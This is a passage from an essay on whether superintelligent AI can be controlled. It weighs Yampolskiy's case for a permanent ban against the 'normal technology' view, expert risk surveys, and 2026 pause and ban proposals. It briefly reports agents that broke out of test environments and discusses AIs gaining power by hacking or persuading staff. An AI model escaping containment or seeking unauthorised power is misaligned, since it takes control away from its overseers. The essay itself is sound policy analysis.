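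They can accept this because the damage is limited. After an accident, engineers investigate and change the design, which makes other reactors safer. The comparison supports Yampolskiy's view that the usual tolerance for risk depends on surviving the failure, but it doesn't show that only a guarantee would be good enough when survival is in doubt.

Yampolskiy doesn't hold consistently to that standard either. In his 2020 paper, he denies that there can be "partial safety" where existence is at stake. But in a later version, quoted by Berlinski, he writes that people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts", and that this is much better than doing nothing. That implies that safety comes in degrees. He could answer that no achievable degree is enough, but then he would have to say how much risk is too much.

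One way to set a limit on acceptable risk is to compare the deaths a superintelligence would be expected to cause with those it would prevent. Suppose it would prevent 10 million deaths that narrow AI couldn't. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, so building it would save lives on average, but a 1 per cent chance means 80 million, so it would not. The break-even risk is one in 800. Counting the future generations that extinction would prevent makes the limit much stricter. Many people would also object to a company risking their lives without their consent, however small the risk. Still, on this approach some risk above zero is acceptable.

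### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that people face a single all-or-nothing test. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world because people and organisations had to change how they worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power if people give it few permissions. They would therefore concentrate on limiting power with methods engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. No single safeguard has to be perfect if there are several and they don't share a weakness. They would also rather make society more resilient than try to stop the technology from spreading.

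Critics reply that a capable system can gain power nobody meant to give it, for example by breaking into a computer or persuading an employee. Intelligence is different from power, but it can be a means of getting it. Competition also gives people reasons to grant AI systems more access, as the coffee company's head did when she let an agent use her email and accounts.

The events of 2026 have weakened some parts of this view more than others. Agents broke out of test environments meant to limit their access. AI spread quickly within the companies that make it, though change may still be slow elsewhere. Anthropic reported that its models led about a quarter of its AI research by August. Ordinary safeguards also had successes. Staff found the agents, contained them and paused training. Anthropic said in November that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to UA.News'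 *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor could cite the fixes as an example of ordinary engineering. Yampolskiy could reply that a leading company had been training its models with 18,000 known weaknesses, and that an attacker might need only one of them.

### Doubts that superintelligence is coming

Some critics think the argument concerns a machine that nobody will build. An essay in the online magazine Persuasion compares intelligence to beauty, which people judge rather than measure. A program that passes a law exam, for instance, can't necessarily practise law. This is a fair warning about test scores, but the case for danger doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. An AI that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion could be dangerous even if it were poor at music.

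The essay also argues that self-improving software is nothing new. Programmers once wrote machine instructions one at a time, then used languages such as Fortran, and can now write in plain English. At each stage the computer did more of the translation, but a person still decided what the program was for. The essay adds that improvement levels off in almost every real process. Thorstad likewise doubts that self-improvement would run away, partly because advances in a field tend to require more and more research effort.

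Whether Good's intelligence explosion happens depends on how each gain compares with the last. If an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10 points of ability, and each later round adds 80 per cent as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed 50 points. If each round adds 120 per cent as much, the total grows without limit. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Even if progress levels off, it might do so far above human ability, which would be enough for Yampolskiy's argument.

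LeCun argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, and that researchers will need systems that learn how the physical world works. If he is right, people have more time to prepare, but Yampolskiy's argument would apply equally to whatever method succeeded.

Progress in 2026 has made it harder to argue that current methods are about to stall. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic claimed in October that its Claude Mythos 5 model had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its designs were at least ten times better than published ones. In November, the company said that unreleased models had helped develop a new algorithm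 related to a major form of encryption.

These results fit poorly with the comparison to Fortran, since the model wasn't translating a design that a person had in mind. But they are the company's own claims. People also chose the goal and had a program to score each attempt. Much research has no such program, and agents did less well on the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave them. The results also don't show that each round of self-improvement would make the next one larger.

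Some scientists, including the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, remain unconvinced. Common Dreams quotes her as writing, in response to industry warnings in November 2026, that "[t]here is no risk superintelligence is coming". She thinks the real danger is the people who control the technology. That concern can be valid even if she is too confident about what machines will be unable to do.

### How likely is catastrophe?

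Estimates range from below 1 per cent to almost 100 per cent, partly because people are answering different questions. Yampolskiy's estimate is among the highest, and it applies only if somebody builds a superintelligence. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, the host gave it as 99.99 per cent "and many more nines", and said that engineers who build the systems usually answer between 1 and 20 per cent.

In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, Yampolskiy says he doesn't put the probability of catastrophe at 100 per cent because one of his proofs might contain a mistake. That possibility seems a good reason for a considerably lower figure. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that his argument as a whole contains a serious mistake. To reach 99 per cent overall, he would have to think catastrophe 90 per cent likely even if the argument failed.

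In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean about 16 per cent. When they asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10 per cent and the mean about 19 per cent.

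These medians are the wrong way round. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so the question about it should have the lower median. Different groups answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the outcome seem more probable. If a change of wording can double the typical answer, the answers are rough impressions. Neither question included a deadline. Most of the invited researchers didn't take part, so the sample may not be typical.

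The Forecasting Research Institute asked a narrower question in a 2022 tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who have good records at predicting world events. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, where extinction included a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median was 3 per cent among the AI experts and 0.38 per cent among the superforecasters. The superforecasters' records come from questions that are settled within a few years, so they are only limited evidence about this one. Both the survey and the tournament took place before the progress of 2026.

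A single expert's estimates can also vary a great deal. Common Dreams gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent, although in 2024 he put the existential threat above 50 per cent. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would become likely. They recommend paying more attention to how people use and govern AI now. Their criticism is fair, but the lack of evidence also makes it hard to claim that the risk is negligible.

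Even 0.38 per cent is about three times the limit of one in 800 in the example above. The estimate also covers futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence, so the same forecasters would presumably give a higher figure if somebody did. The limit depended on an invented benefit of 10 million lives, but someone who wants to go ahead given these estimates needs either a very large benefit or a good reason to think the estimates are too high.

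### A permanent ban or a conditional one

Yampolskiy thinks a pause would not be enough and wants a permanent ban, but only on general superintelligence. He told a forum in Seoul in September 2026 that narrow systems could provide much of AI's financial and scientific benefit, according to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026).

On The Great Simplification, he called stopping easy because "[y]ou don't have to do anything". But he also said in the interview that a company that stopped alone would lose its place to its rivals, so they all have to stop together. He thinks the leaders of the United States and China have a selfish reason to make them stop, since whoever builds something more capable than all of humanity will no longer be in charge. That should persuade a leader who already believes that control is impossible, but one who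 trusts her own scientists to control the system has an incentive to keep building.

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter published in October 2025, calls for a ban that would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be safe and controllable. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The ban should be permanent if Yampolskiy is right, because scientists will never have good grounds to agree, but it can end if he is wrong. The Statement is easier to defend because its supporters needn't accept any of his proofs. Scientists could also agree that a system was safe enough without believing that it would never fail.

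Politicians have started to propose such laws. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links them to growing fear of systems escaping human control. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international agreement. Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in the United States. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban superintelligence, create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. On 2 December, Sanders was still asking the Senate to act, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

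Legislators need a definition that regulators can apply before a system exists. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". Under that definition, a company could claim that its system was controllable and therefore legal. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce, but they would rule out some harmless systems and might miss a dangerous one that used less.

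### A slower pace or no pause

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to pace AI development, and published a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. After training a model that advanced the frontier, it would also wait 14 days before using that model to research improvements to later ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let the government halt any model too powerful to contain easily.

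Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human abilities, with new safeguards before each threshold. They wrote that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This is close to Yampolskiy's argument about prediction and oversight, and it comes from people with a strong financial interest in building such systems. However, OpenAI also wants common standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and such standards can benefit the companies already in the lead.

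Miotti objects that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction. Miotti (2026) argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. Aguirre (2026), in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement*, welcomes world leaders' calls for a slower pace but says the situation needs practical solutions.

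A delay helps if people use the time to lower the risk, so Miotti goes too far in saying it would do nothing. But the delay has to be long enough for that work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is still very little time for a problem like corrigibility, which researchers have worked on for more than a decade.

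Supporters of continued development argue that stopping would also be dangerous. The Persuasion essay argues that AI could help people develop vaccines, deflect asteroids and cope with climate change, so holding it back might leave them more vulnerable to other catastrophes. It recommends government standards and testing instead of a ban. The formula applies to those catastrophes too. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that only a superintelligence could prevent, the risk without one would be about 10 per cent over a century. But the essay doesn't show that these tasks need a superintelligence, and narrow tools might handle many of them.

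Common Dreams describes another argument for continuing to develop superintelligence, that the United States can't let China build it first. This argument has some force if the winner could control the result, but much less if Yampolskiy is right, since both countries would lose. Leaders who are unsure could still prefer an agreement that stopped both countries, if each could check that the other was complying.

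### Whether a ban could last

A permanent ban has to last for ever too. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody secretly builds superintelligent AI anyway, the ban has only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The risk might well rise as computing gets cheaper and more groups can afford to try. Governments have some power over companies within their reach. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which led the company to disable both. A secret project in another country would be much harder to stop.

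Yampolskiy could reply that people can survive the failure of a ban if they discover the banned project in time, and that even a ban that eventually fails gives them more years to live and to work on safety. This is a good reason to support a ban, although the group that finally broke it might be less careful than today's companies. But it defends the ban as a way to reduce risk, not as a guarantee of safety. Someone who judges the ban that way can't reject a proposed superintelligence just because no one can guarantee control of it, and would have to compare the risks of building it with the risks of trying to prevent it.
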